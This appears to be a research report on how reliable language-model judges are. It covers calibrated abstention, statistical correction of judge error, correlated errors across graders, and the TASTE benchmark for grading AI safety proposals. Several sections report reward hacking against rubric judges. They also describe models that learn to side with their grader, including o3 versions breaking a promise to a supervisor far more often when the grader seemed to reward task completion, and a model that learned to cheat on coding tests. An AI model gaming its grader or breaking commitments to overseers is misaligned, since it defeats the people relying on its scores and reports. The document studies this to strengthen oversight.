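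### Estimating a judge's confidence

*Trust or Escalate* (Jung, Brahman and Choi, 2024) describes a system that gives a verdict only when a judge is likely to agree with people, which requires a measure of the judge's confidence. The most obvious measure, the probability that the judge assigns to its preferred answer, was a poor guide. On AlpacaEval, a set of chatbot answers with human preferences, GPT-4-turbo's probabilities differed from its rate of agreement with people by 22 percentage points on average and were generally too high. Asking the model to state its confidence as a number worked no better.

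In Jung and colleagues' alternative, Simulated Annotators, the judge evaluates the same case five times. Each time, its instructions include five examples of how a particular human annotator chose between two answers. The system averages the probabilities from the five judgments, so its confidence is low if they disagree. This reduced the average gap to 9.5 points.

The researchers attribute the improvement to simulating different people's preferences. But when they replaced the annotators' choices in the examples with random ones, the gap was still only 11.3 points. Most of the improvement on this dataset therefore seems to come from averaging over several sets of examples, regardless of whose preferences they contain.

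### Choosing a threshold

Let $f(x)$ be the judge's verdict on case $x$ and $c(x)$ its confidence. The judge gives a verdict only if $c(x)$ is at least a threshold $\lambda$. The user chooses the highest acceptable rate of disagreement with people, $\alpha$, and an acceptable chance $\delta$ that the calibration will fail to achieve it. Jung and colleagues then set the threshold with about 500 cases that people have already judged:

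1. Start with a very strict threshold, such as 0.999. Count the $n$ calibration cases that meet it, and the $k$ among them on which the judge and people disagree.
2. Find the highest true disagreement rate that is still reasonably compatible with this count:

$$R^{+} = \max\{R : \Pr(\text{Binomial}(n,R) \le k) \ge \delta\}.$$

3. If $R^{+}$ is no more than $\alpha$, lower the threshold slightly and repeat.
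4. When $R^{+}$ exceeds $\alpha$, stop and keep the last threshold that passed.

Suppose $\alpha$ and $\delta$ are both 10%, and 200 of the calibration cases meet some threshold. The threshold passes with 14 disagreements, which give an $R^{+}$ of 9.9%, but fails with 15, which give 10.5%. A guarantee of 90% agreement therefore requires the judge to reach 93% agreement in a sample of this size.

If $\hat\lambda$ is the chosen threshold and $y$ is the human verdict (the majority's, if several people judged the case), then with probability at least $1-\delta$ over the choice of calibration cases,

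$$\Pr\big(f(x)=y \mid c(x)\ge\hat\lambda\big) \ge 1-\alpha.$$

The guarantee holds because the procedure must pass the thresholds in order, from strictest to loosest. A threshold is unsafe if its true disagreement rate is above $\alpha$. The procedure can end at an unsafe threshold only if the strictest unsafe one passes, and the chance of that is at most $\delta$, even if the list has hundreds of thresholds.

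The main assumption is that the calibration cases and the future cases are independent draws from the same population. The judge and its confidence estimates don't have to be accurate. If they aren't, the judge abstains more often.

### A cascade of judges

To save money, Jung and colleagues start with a cheap judge, Mistral-7B, and pass the cases on which it abstains to GPT-3.5-turbo and then to GPT-4-turbo. They set each judge's threshold using only the calibration cases on which the earlier judges abstained, and allow each judge a failure chance of $\delta/3$, so the chance that any of them fails is at most $\delta$. The cascade's overall disagreement rate is a weighted average of the three judges' rates, so it stays below $\alpha$ if all three do.

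The researchers repeated each experiment 1,000 times, with a different random choice of calibration cases each time and $\delta$ set to 10%.

| Cases | GPT-4-turbo's agreement with people on all cases | Promised agreement | Share of cases decided | Runs that kept the promise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries of online posts (TL;DR) | 76% | 90% | 56% | 91% |
| Chatbot answers (ChatArena) | 78% | 85% | 63% | 91% |
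| Chatbot answers, with ties allowed (Auto-J) | 63% | 80% | 43% | 90% |

The promised agreement was reached in just over 90% of runs, as the theory predicts. The safety margin in step 2 is essential. When the researchers used GPT-4-turbo alone and dropped the margin, accepting any threshold at which the calibration sample showed the promised agreement, the model decided about as many cases but reached that agreement in only about half of the runs.

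The savings depend on the setup. On ChatArena, when each judge was asked once per case, the judges decided 61% of cases at about two-thirds of the cost of putting every case to GPT-4-turbo once. Using five simulated annotators raised the share to 63% but cost 2.8 times as much as the single GPT-4-turbo pass.

### Newer abstaining judges

*SCOPE* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026) shows the judge each pair of answers in both orders and averages its preferences. If the judge merely favours whichever answer comes first, the average is close to 50% and the judge abstains.

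Their rule for choosing the threshold also allows more disagreements. It accepts $k$ disagreements among $n$ accepted calibration cases if $k \le \alpha n - 1$. When $\alpha$ is 10%, that is 19 out of 200, compared with 14 under Jung and colleagues' rule. The guarantee is weaker, however. The disagreement rate stays below 10% on average over all the calibration samples the user might have drawn, but the user's one sample may produce a threshold that is too lenient. Jung and colleagues limit the chance of this to $\delta$.

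With disagreement with people limited to 10%, a judge based on Llama-3.1-70B decided 54% of cases on MT-Bench, a chatbot benchmark, and 94% on RewardBench, where it agreed with people more often to begin with. Average disagreement was just under 10% on both.

A judge may be uncertain about a factual question because it lacks information. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (Badshah, Emami and Sajjad, 2026), a later paper by the same researchers, has an uncertain judge search the web and try again before it abstains. Each attempt has its own threshold. The main guarantee applies to a pair of thresholds fixed in advance, but the usual procedure tries many pairs and picks the one that accepts the most cases, which favours pairs that did well by luck. The researchers also report a stricter version that corrects for this selection.

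*Multi-Expert Conformal Risk Control for Pairwise LLM Judging in Open-Ended Dialogue* (2026) combines several judges, which helps less if they make the same mistakes.

### Comparison with the routing in Texas

Texas also sends low-confidence answers to people, but it uses a percentile cut-off, which fixes the amount of human work while the error rate varies. The estimated error rate among scores left to the engine ranged from 2% on rewriting questions to 17% on reading questions. Jung and colleagues instead fix the error rate, so the amount of human work varies. If Texas had promised 90% agreement, it would have sent far more reading answers to people and probably fewer rewriting answers.

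In Texas, people decide the official score of a referred answer. In *Trust or Escalate*, "escalate" means passing a case to a stronger model, and a case that the last model is too unsure to judge gets no verdict. *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* flags such cases for human review, but according to a footnote, the researchers did not implement the review and left these cases out of the results. The multi-judge system for dialogue treats referral to a person as optional. These experiments therefore show how well model judges select cases to refer, but not how well people decide those cases.

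One result suggests that people would find many of the referred cases hard. Jung and colleagues had three to five people judge each of a sample of ChatArena cases. On average, 90% of the judges sided with the majority on cases that the system decided, and 82% did on cases where it abstained. Even if everyone chose at random, 69% to 75% would be in the majority on average, so 82% is weaker agreement than it sounds. A single reviewer's verdict on such a case may be little more than a personal preference, which is a reason to use two readers, as Texas does for essays.

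Texas also audits its engine with a random sample of answers. The abstaining judges use a random sample only for calibration, and none of their guarantees includes later checks on accepted verdicts. A developer could easily add such checks. If people reviewed 400 randomly chosen accepted verdicts and disagreed with 15% of them, that would be strong evidence that a guarantee of 90% agreement no longer held.

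### A guarantee for the average case

A promise of 90% agreement applies to all accepted cases taken together. Suppose a judge accepts 10,000 cases, of which 9,000 are everyday questions and 1,000 are medical. If it disagrees with people on 6% of the everyday questions and 40% of the medical ones, the overall rate is

$$\frac{540+400}{10{,}000} = 9.4\%.$$

The judge meets its guarantee, although it is unfit to grade medical answers. Someone checking the calibration sample would probably miss this problem unless they sorted the cases by topic. If 200 calibration cases met the threshold, only about 20 would be medical.

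A developer who knows that medical questions matter can calibrate them separately, but this requires another few hundred human verdicts. *A CaLLM Judge is a Better Judge* proposes adjusting the judge's confidence for many groups at once. It treats each bias as a group of cases on which that confidence is wrong, such as overconfidence in answers from the judge's own model family. In tests, this reduced errors on groups the researchers had specified and on groups they had not. The adjustment is still an average over each group, and an unusual medical question could be much riskier than a typical one.

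### Correcting a judge's average error

Developers often want to know how good a system is overall, and abstentions make this harder to measure. If a chatbot wins 60% of the 600 comparisons that a judge decides and 45% of the 400 that the judge leaves undecided, its true win rate is 54%. Dropping the undecided cases would overstate that rate by six percentage points.

An alternative is to let the judge grade everything and use a human-labelled sample to correct the average. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, start with the share $p$ of responses that the judge marks correct. Let $q_1$ be the share of truly correct responses that it accepts, and $q_0$ the share of truly incorrect responses that it rejects. The corrected estimate of the system's accuracy is

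$$\hat\theta = \frac{p+q_0-1}{q_0+q_1-1}.$$

Suppose a judge grades 10,000 responses and marks 60% of them correct. People label a random sample of 200 other responses from the same system and find 100 correct and 100 incorrect. The judge accepts 90 of the correct ones and rejects 70 of the incorrect ones, so $q_1=0.9$ and $q_0=0.7$. The corrected accuracy is

$$\frac{0.6+0.7-1}{0.7+0.9-1} = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 50\%.$$

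Prediction-powered inference, which *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) analyses, is more direct. It subtracts the judge's average error on the labelled sample from the judge's overall figure. In the example, the judge accepted 120 of the 200 labelled responses when only 100 were correct, so its average error was 10 percentage points and the corrected figure is $60\% - 10\% = 50\%$.

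The two methods differ in precision. The margins below follow from the standard variance formulas.

| Method | Estimated accuracy | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| Judge alone, 10,000 responses | 60% | ±1 point |
| Human labels alone, 200 responses | 50% | ±7 points |
| Correction with $q_0$ and $q_1$ | 50% | ±9 points |
| Prediction-powered inference | 50% | ±6 points |

The uncorrected figure looks very precise but is wrong by ten points. With a judge this poor, the 10,000 machine verdicts add almost nothing to the 200 human labels, and the correction formula gives a less precise answer than the labels alone. If the judge were right 95% of the time on both kinds of response, the margin for prediction-powered inference would fall to about three points. Achieving that margin with human labels alone would take about 900 of them.

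Lee and colleagues prefer their formula because it remains valid when the system's true accuracy differs between the labelled sample and the test, as long as $q_0$ and $q_1$ stay the same. Prediction-powered inference can be biased in that case.

Very small samples are risky with either method. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026), which introduces software for such corrections, sets a minimum of 15 labelled cases. In its simulations, standard tests on uncorrected judge scores found differences that did not exist.

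### When the judge or the systems change

A threshold or correction applies only to the version of the judge it was set for. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, had old and new versions of three openly available judges score the same machine-learning research proposals. Qwen's new version was more lenient by about 0.3 standard deviations. Mistral's new version gave 93% of the proposals the same score, although it wrote a specific rationale for each one. Switching versions replaced between 37% and 59% of the proposals in the top 30%. Some of that change was due to judges scoring inconsistently even when the same version scores a proposal twice, but the new versions added 12 to 35 percentage points.

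Scores also changed between later commercial models, with GPT-5.5 scoring the proposals 0.73 standard deviations lower than GPT-5.4. For 33% of the proposals, only one of the two models gave a score that met the cut-off. Adjusting the scores with a small reference set reduced this share to 19%.

Zhang and Yang propose a check much like trend scoring, in which the new judge scores a fixed set of reference cases before the developer relies on it. The check takes about 200 calls. If most of the scores are identical, or if they no longer separate sound proposals from flawed ones, the developer should not use the new judge. If its ranking of the cases differs from the old judge's by more than ordinary inconsistency would explain, the developer should rescore the old cases or keep the old judge. If only the average score has changed, adjusting the scores is enough.

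They studied scores rather than confidence thresholds, but a confidence of 0.8 may also mean something different in a new version of the judge. The developer can correct for this by running the new version on the old calibration cases and choosing the threshold again, which requires no new human labels. If the developer tries ten versions and keeps the one that decides the most cases, however, the developer should allow each one a failure chance of only $\delta/10$.

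New systems pose a bigger problem, because the existing human labels describe other systems' answers. Jung and colleagues tested this by calibrating on answers from some chatbots and judging answers from others. The judge still reached the promised 85% agreement in 91% of runs, although the share of cases it decided fell from 63% to 55%. This is encouraging for chatbots of the same generation, but the test did not include systems trained to please the judge.

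*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) reports a case where reusing one model's calibration for another failed badly. On biology questions from MMLU-Pro, an exam-style benchmark, $q_0+q_1-1$ for the judge Mistral Large was 0.38 on answers from Qwen 2.5 7B but only 0.09 on answers from Gemma 3 12B. A value of zero would mean that the judge's verdicts did not distinguish right answers from wrong ones. Applying one model's calibration to both could produce a confident conclusion that the less accurate model was better.

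The earlier example shows how this can happen. Suppose a new system is also right 50% of the time, but its wrong answers are more persuasive, so the judge rejects only half of them instead of 70%. The judge now marks 70% of the responses correct, and the old correction gives

$$\frac{0.7+0.7-1}{0.7+0.9-1} = 67\%.$$

The new system appears 17 points better although it is no better. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring how well the judge grades each system, using human-labelled answers from that system, before sharing one calibration between them.

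## Errors that two graders share

A developer who doubts a language-model judge can add a second one and have a person review any case where the two disagree. This is the GRE's discrepancy trigger with a model in place of the human rater. It catches one grader's error only if the other grader doesn't share it. On the GRE, one grader was a person and the other a program that measured features of the text, so they had different weaknesses. Two language models may have learned from much the same text, so they may have the same weaknesses.

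### What a discrepancy trigger misses

Suppose two graders mark answers right or wrong, and each gives the wrong verdict on a share $p$ of cases. With only two possible verdicts, two wrong ones always agree. If the graders' errors have a correlation of $\rho$, then

$$P(\text{both wrong}) = p^2 + \rho\,p(1-p).$$

The $p^2$ is what chance alone would produce, and the other term is the excess due to correlation. The trigger flags a case when exactly one grader is wrong, so

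$$\text{share of cases flagged} = 2p(1-p)(1-\rho),$$

$$\text{share of one grader's errors exposed} = (1-p)(1-\rho).$$

Here are the results when each grader is wrong on 10% of cases.

| Correlation of errors | Cases flagged | First grader's errors exposed | Error rate where the graders agree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 18% | 90% | 1.2% |
| 0.2 | 14.4% | 72% | 3.3% |
| 0.4 | 10.8% | 54% | 5.2% |
| 0.6 | 7.2% | 36% | 6.9% |
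| 0.8 | 3.6% | 18% | 8.5% |

As the correlation rises, people have fewer cases to read and the graders appear more reliable, while the trigger misses more and more errors.

Better graders also disagree less. Two independent graders who are each wrong on about 3.7% of cases would disagree on 7.2% of them, the same rate as two graders who are each wrong on 10% of cases and whose errors have a correlation of 0.6. In 10,000 cases, the independent pair would both be wrong about 14 times and the correlated pair 640 times. A falling rate of disagreement therefore doesn't show whether the graders have improved or their errors have become more correlated.

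Agreement between graders doesn't establish that they are correct. *Semantic Calibration Prevails Where Token Confidence Fails* (2026) reports that three judges from different developers agreed on 97.74% of 10,000 answers, and concludes that its measure of correctness is stable. This is good evidence that swapping one of these judges for another would hardly change the results, but it doesn't show how often all three were wrong.

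### Evidence that models make the same mistakes

When there are more than two possible verdicts, two wrong graders may still disagree, which triggers human review. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) measured how often each pair of models gave the same answer to questions that both got wrong. They used models' answers to multiple-choice questions from two public leaderboards.

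| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Pairs' average rate of choosing the same wrong answer | Rate if they chose among wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |

Two models on Helm, one from Google and one from the company Writer, chose the same wrong answer more than 99.8% of the time, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

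More accurate models had more similar errors. On Helm, the rate of matching errors was about 13.5 percentage points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, but only 2.2 points higher when they came from the same company. On Hugging Face, sharing a company or an architecture mattered somewhat more than accuracy.

Even models with little in common internally can choose the same wrong answer more often than random choice predicts, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) makes this point about raw agreement in general. The answer key may also be wrong on some questions, and two models that answered those correctly would be counted as sharing an error. So the gap between 60% and 33% doesn't measure how much the models have in common internally.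 But whatever the reason two graders give the same wrong answer, a discrepancy trigger won't send it to a human reviewer.

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, built a measure that corrects for accuracy, called CAPA:

$$\text{CAPA} = \frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the chance that two models give the same answer, calculated from the probabilities they assign to each option, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is the same chance for two independent models with the same accuracy. Suppose two models are each right on 70% of four-option questions. Independent models would both be right 49% of the time and pick the same wrong option 3% of the time, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If the models agree on 76% of questions, CAPA is $0.24/0.48 = 0.5$.

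Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five bands by accuracy and compared each model with others in its band from different developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both benchmarks, MMLU-Pro and Big-Bench Hard. Harder questions produced only slightly more similar answers, so difficulty is not the main explanation. The study covers only multiple-choice questions and models with publicly available weights, all well behind today's best.

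The similarity also affects grading. Nine models judged free-text answers from 39 models to 8,707 questions, without seeing the correct answers. The judges gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy (partial correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice version of the test, Qwen2.5-7B had scored lower than Llama-3.1-70B (41% versus 51%).

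Kim and colleagues used one model's answers as the key for marking other models. This overstated the accuracy of models weaker than the judge, because wrong answers they shared with it were marked as correct. It also understated the accuracy of stronger models, because their right answers were marked as wrong wherever the judge's own answer was wrong.

*The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports a much higher figure for forecasting. On 568 questions about future events, the errors of models from three leading companies had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 among human forecasters. However, the human range comes from other research, and a surprising event makes every sensible forecaster wrong in the same direction. If three forecasters gave every event a 50% chance, their errors would be perfectly correlated even if they had never shared a source.

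### Nine judges worth two

A developer might hope that a larger panel would solve the problem. If $k$ judges' errors have an average correlation of $\bar\rho$, the panel is worth about

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\bar\rho}$$

independent votes. However many judges join, this can never exceed $1/\bar\rho$.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied the formula to nine models from seven families, including versions of GPT, Claude and Gemini. The judges had to say whether one sentence implied another, contradicted it or did neither. Each of the 1,000 items had labels from 100 people, and Kohli counted a judge as wrong if it differed from the most common label. The average correlation between the judges' errors was 0.39, which made the nine judges equivalent to 2.2 independent votes. The panel was right on 72.0% of items and its best member on 71.8%. Asking the judges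 to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

Some of this correlation comes from ambiguity in the items, many of which were chosen because human labels were divided. Ten labels drawn at random from the human answers to the same items carried only as much information as 5.8 independent votes. But ambiguity can't explain all of the correlation, which was also high (0.44) on RewardBench, a set of paired answers with definite right choices. On that set, the panel was right 92.7% of the time and the best single judge 95.5%. If two judges with that correlation were each wrong on 10% of cases, their disagreements would expose about half of each judge's errors.

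In Kohli's figures, a panel of nine judges was unanimous on 319 items and wrong on 29 of them (9.1%). The majority was wrong on about 251 of the other 681. A discrepancy trigger that sent every item with any disagreement to human reviewers would therefore expose 90% of the panel's errors, but the reviewers would have to read 68% of the items. Sending only items with a wider split would reduce their work but miss more errors.

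Using samples from the same collections, Li, Yu and Li (2026) found in *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?* that 32 judges were still worth about two votes by this measure, almost no more than nine judges.

Even so, panels can be useful. *SynthAVE* (2026), on labelling products for online shops, used 21 combinations of models and instructions as judges. The panel was equivalent to only 2.6 independent votes, yet it did better than any single judge. Averaging judges' scores removes most of their individual errors but keeps the error they share. For 21 equally good judges with a correlation of 0.36, averaging would reduce the standard deviation of the error by 38%, and an unlimited number of such judges would reduce it by 40%.

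Other results in favour of panels come from small samples. In *GradeLegal*, Al Zubaer, Wendlinger and colleagues (2026) had 27 models grade 71 criminal law answers and 16 public law answers from German law examinations. Pooling several graders raised quadratic weighted kappa by up to 0.15 over the best member. *AURA-Eval* (2026) compared three-judge panels on 243 cases, and the two most accurate each combined judges from three developers.

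### Training on the grader's verdicts

Test takers rarely learn from a scoring engine. A pupil gets one score, often months later, and even a coaching school sees too few scores to work out an engine's faults quickly. An AI system, by contrast, may get a score for every answer it produces during training. Reinforcement learning makes the kinds of answers that scored well more likely, whether the answers were good or the grader was wrong.

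*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) writes a judge's score as the true quality of the answer, plus a bias, plus noise. Suppose quality varies between answers with a standard deviation of 1 point and the bias with a standard deviation of 0.5, independently of quality, and ignore the noise. If a developer keeps the answers that the grader scores highly, each extra point of score will contain on average

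$$\frac{1^2}{1^2+0.5^2}=0.8$$

points of quality and 0.2 points of bias. A second grader, with biases of the same size that correlate at 0.6 with the first grader's, would rate those answers 0.92 points higher. It would thus reveal only 0.08 of the 0.2 points of overrating. That is 40%, or $1-\rho$, the same factor that limits the discrepancy trigger.

This example only selects among existing answers, but training can produce new ones that exploit the bias more than any of the originals did. Leo Gao and colleagues studied this in 2023 with reward models, which learn to predict which answers people prefer. *RubricArmor* (2026) recounts their finding that training a system against such a model beyond a certain point lowered the system's score from a separate "gold" reward model that stood in for the truth. Researchers have since tried combining several reward models to limit this effect.

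In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) repeated the exercise with language-model judges. They trained a small model, Qwen2.5-7B, to answer medical and scientific questions. During training, one judge checked each answer against a list of criteria written for that question. Every 25 steps, three stronger models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which played no part in the training, checked the answers against the same lists.

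The researchers measured how often all three outside judges refused credit on criteria for which the training judge had just begun to give it. With a weak training judge, GPT-4o-mini, the rate rose from 39% to 65% on medical questions and from 63% to 75% on scientific ones. The training judge's scores kept rising after the outside judges' scores had levelled off. With a stronger judge, GPT-OSS-120B, the rate stayed between 15% and 28% and didn't grow. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was nearly the same. For example, both gave credit when an answer met only part of a criterion.

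A different problem remained even with the strong judge. When the three outside models used the lists of criteria, they preferred the trained model's medical answers to the original model's on 85.8% of questions. When they compared the answers without the lists, they preferred the original model's on 78.4%. Training had made the answers more complete, but also longer, less relevant and less accurate. About 90% of the weight in the lists went to things an answer should contain, and little to things it should avoid. The three judges came from different companies but made the same error because they used the same lists, as well-trained human raters would.

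### Models that follow the grader

A trained system could learn to repeat a grader's errors because answers containing them scored higher, even if it has no representation of the grader. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026) asked whether a model's behaviour also comes to depend on what it believes the grader rewards. This is hard to test because a model that aims to satisfy its users and one that aims to satisfy its grader behave alike whenever the grader rewards what users want.

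The researchers, from Apollo Research and OpenAI, therefore separated the two:

1. They wrote thousands of artificial documents, such as news articles and memos, in which the grader preferred one style of code and users or OpenAI's leadership preferred the opposite.
2. They trained one copy of the model on these documents, and another copy on documents with the preferences reversed.
3. They gave both copies the same coding tasks, without mentioning anyone's preference, and compared how often each style appeared.

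If the style changes with the grader's supposed preference, the model is siding with the grader. The grader's preference has to be contrasted with users' because a model that reads only about the grader may infer that users want the same thing. The team tested the method on models it had trained to please either the grader, users or OpenAI's leadership. The method usually identified the right target, although the model trained to please users often still favoured the grader.

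They then tested four versions of OpenAI's o3, saved at different stages of one reinforcement-learning run without safety training. On average across 14 sets of coding tasks, later versions sided more with the grader. Their choices changed much less in conflicts that didn't involve the grader, such as those between users and OpenAI's leadership.

In another test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool and could finish its task only by breaking the promise. This is how often it did so.

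| Version of o3 | Documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task | Documents implied that the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

In each case, the documents described OpenAI's leadership as preferring the opposite. The late version was therefore very honest when it expected the grader to reward honesty, and the 9% would look like an excellent result on a safety test.

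Højmark and colleagues note that their evidence comes from a single training run and mostly from short programming tasks, and that the increase was weak or uncertain on some of them. Training on the documents may also have changed the models in unintended ways. But a separate experiment by Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, points in the same direction. After training that led gpt-oss-120b to cheat on coding tests, the grader's preference shifted the model's coding style by 86 percentage points on average, up from 33 before.

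For a pair of similar graders, the 10% error rate in the first table would then no longer depend only on the cases. A system that follows its grader would produce more of the answers that the grader wrongly accepts, and a second grader that tends to make the same errors would accept many of them too.

### Graders that fail differently

Choosing graders from different developers reduces shared errors somewhat. In *SynthAVE*, the average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.53 when they came from the same family and 0.34 when they came from different families. If each judge were wrong on 10% of cases, the lower correlation would raise the share of a judge's errors exposed by disagreement from 42% to 59%. Kohli found a much smaller difference (0.44 against 0.39), and the three most similar pairs each combined models from different companies, with Claude and Gemini the most similar.

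Choosing judges by their measured errors makes more sense than choosing them by their makers. Li, Yu and Li started with panels of the five or seven most accurate judges and replaced one or two members. The best replacements made the judges' errors more varied and raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.1 percentage points. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the ones they added ranked 15th or lower. They compared thousands of panels on the same items, so some of the gain may be luck. The method also requires items that people have already labelled.

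More disagreement between graders doesn't always make review more useful. A second grader that tossed a coin would expose half of the first grader's errors, more than the 36% that a good but similar grader exposes. But it would also flag half of all cases, and only one in ten of those would contain an error by the first grader, compared with half of the cases flagged by the similar grader.

Using a different grading method may do more to address shared errors than using a model from a different company. Mahmoud and colleagues found the fault in their rubrics by having the same three models judge without the rubrics. For code, running the program is a different kind of check from reading it. There is also a case for excluding judges related to the system under test. In *Who Judges Matters*, Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026) found that each of four model families favoured its own answers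 by 3.4 to 8.4 percentage points.

Planted answers can reveal some shared errors with little effort. For each case in *GPBam* (2026), a set of German law examinations, the three judges also grade the model solution, the solution to a different case, and an answer that merely repeats the facts. If all three gave a good mark to the answer that repeats the facts, the error would be clear even to someone without legal training. But planted answers test only for faults that someone has thought of.

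### Reading cases on which the graders agree

People can find shared errors directly by reading a random sample of the cases where the graders agree. In the first table, the error rate among these cases is 1.2% for independent graders and 6.9% at a correlation of 0.6. In a sample of 500, people would find about 6 errors with independent graders and 34 with correlated ones, a difference far too large to be chance.

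Together with the flagged cases, which people read anyway, the sample also yields the correlation. Suppose the graders agree on 92.8% of cases and people find errors in 6.9% of the sample. Both graders are then wrong on $0.928 \times 0.069 = 6.4\%$ of all cases. If people also find that each grader is the one at fault in half of the flagged 7.2%, each is wrong on $6.4\% + 3.6\% = 10\%$ of cases, and

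$$\rho = \frac{0.064-0.1^2}{0.1\times0.9} = 0.6.$$

A developer who repeats this every few months can tell whether falling disagreement comes from better graders or from more similar ones.

The readers should not see the graders' verdicts, which might sway them. They will also make mistakes. If they misjudge 5% of cases at random, they will dispute about 6% of agreed verdicts when the graders' errors are independent and 11% when the errors have a correlation of 0.6. Five hundred readings are still enough to distinguish these rates, but a second reader would have to check the disputed cases before anyone treated the figures as error rates. As in Massachusetts, the sample measures how common errors are but does not correct those in cases that nobody reads.

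### Keeping human verdicts out of training

Once a developer has used human verdicts to retrain a grader, those verdicts are no longer a fair test of it. Using verdicts to choose between versions of a system has the same effect to a lesser degree. Suppose 20 versions each give an acceptable answer 80% of the time, and people judge 500 answers from each. The version that looks best will score about 83% by luck alone, so the developer needs fresh verdicts on it to learn its true rate.

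*Rubric Dropout* (2026) compares the training grader's scores with those of a stronger judge from another model family that takes no part in training. If the two scores diverge during training, the system is probably learning to exploit its grader's errors. A judge that is always too generous by the same amount can't make one score rise while the other falls. If both scores rise, the system may be improving, or the outside judge may share the errors that training rewards. Only human verdicts can separate these two explanations, and only to the extent that people don't make the same errors.

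*Rubric Dropout* used models as its outside judges, and so did Mahmoud and colleagues in their main comparisons. Mahmoud and colleagues checked theirs against human experts and found that the models agreed with the experts about as well as experts typically agree with each other. They acknowledge that the outside judges could still share failures with the training judge. A check on one set of answers also may not hold for answers produced later in training, so people have to keep judging new ones.

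## AI safety proposals: grading where experts disagree

Human review of an AI grader assumes that people can recognise a good answer, which is doubtful for research proposals. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) had language models choose the better of two proposals for AI safety research. The standard was the preferences of experienced researchers, because there was no independent measure of a proposal's worth. But when two of these researchers separately judged the same pair of proposals, they agreed only 53% of the time, when chance would give 50%.

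### How TASTE got its pairs and labels

Baig and colleagues started with 93 proposals that researchers had written for the Anthropic Fellows Program, a four-month research fellowship. Claude Opus 4.6 worked out questions that might have prompted these proposals, then wrote new proposals to answer those questions. After several rounds of filtering, the team had three short proposals for each of 45 questions.

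Ten researchers, with six months to four years of experience in AI safety, judged the results. Four of them read each set of three proposals and scored each proposal from 1 (typical of a language model) to 5 (the level of an experienced full-time researcher). They also rated their confidence as weak, medium or strong. The four then split into two pairs, discussed their disagreements and revised their scores.

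A pair of proposals could enter the benchmark if one researcher, after discussion, scored the two proposals at least two points apart and had strong confidence in both scores. That researcher's preference became the label. This produced 166 pairs, but one proposal appeared in 40 of them, so the team limited each proposal to ten appearances, which left 92 pairs drawn from 50 proposals. Each label is therefore one researcher's confident judgment, and a single researcher supplied 38 of the 92.

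The team estimated how often another researcher would agree with a label by using scores from the two researchers who had not discussed the proposals with the labeller. For each proposal, they drew one of those two scores at random, then checked whether the labeller's favourite had the higher score. The two scores often came from different people, because most pairs combine proposals written for different questions. Seven pairs gave only ties, and agreement on the other 85 was 77%.

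| Way of estimating human agreement | Result |
|---|---|
| Main estimate, 85 pairs | 77% |
| Other ways of choosing which pairs to drop under the ten-appearance limit | 70–82% |
| Without the four most frequent proposals | about 70% |
| Only the 50 pairs where another researcher had scored both proposals | 83% |

### How the models did

The best of 19 models, Claude Fable 5, matched 60% of the labels, and the worst, Gemini 3.1 Pro, matched 41%. With 92 pairs, a result of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, and the true uncertainty is larger because the same proposals recur across pairs. If all 19 models had guessed independently, the best would have scored about 60% on average. Fable 5's score rose from 48% to 60% as it spent more effort on reasoning, which is some evidence that it was doing more than guessing.

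Newer models did no better. Kimi K3 and Claude Opus 5, both released in July 2026, after Fable 5, matched 59% and 51% of the labels. On 92 pairs, guessing could plausibly score as low as about 40%, so even Gemini 3.1 Pro's 41% could be bad luck.

Baig and colleagues found that when both proposals in a pair answered the same question, the models focused on how well each one answered it, although their rubric told graders not to. On those 18 pairs, Fable 5 matched 31% of the labels with the question visible and 47% with it hidden.

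### The testing limits as an exercise

The limits that testing agencies set for scoring engines, mostly from experience with essays, can also be tried on these results. With two equally likely options, chance agreement is 50%, and quadratic weighted kappa is the same as plain kappa. If $a$ is the rate of exact agreement,

$$\kappa = \frac{a-0.5}{1-0.5} = 2a-1.$$

| Measure | Another researcher | Fable 5 | Gap | Largest gap allowed |
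|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact agreement | 77% | 60% | 17 points | 5.25 points (Texas) |
| Kappa | 0.54 | 0.20 | 0.34 | 0.10 |

Fable 5 fails both tests by a wide margin, but the researchers would fail them too. With two options, the usual minimum kappa of 0.70 requires 85% agreement. The researchers' 0.54 is below that, and also below 0.60, the level of human agreement that ETS finds an engine nearly always needs. These minimums are harsh for a two-way choice because short scales tend to lower kappa. Still, a testing agency with these figures would probably rewrite the question or retrain the raters before evaluating any engine.

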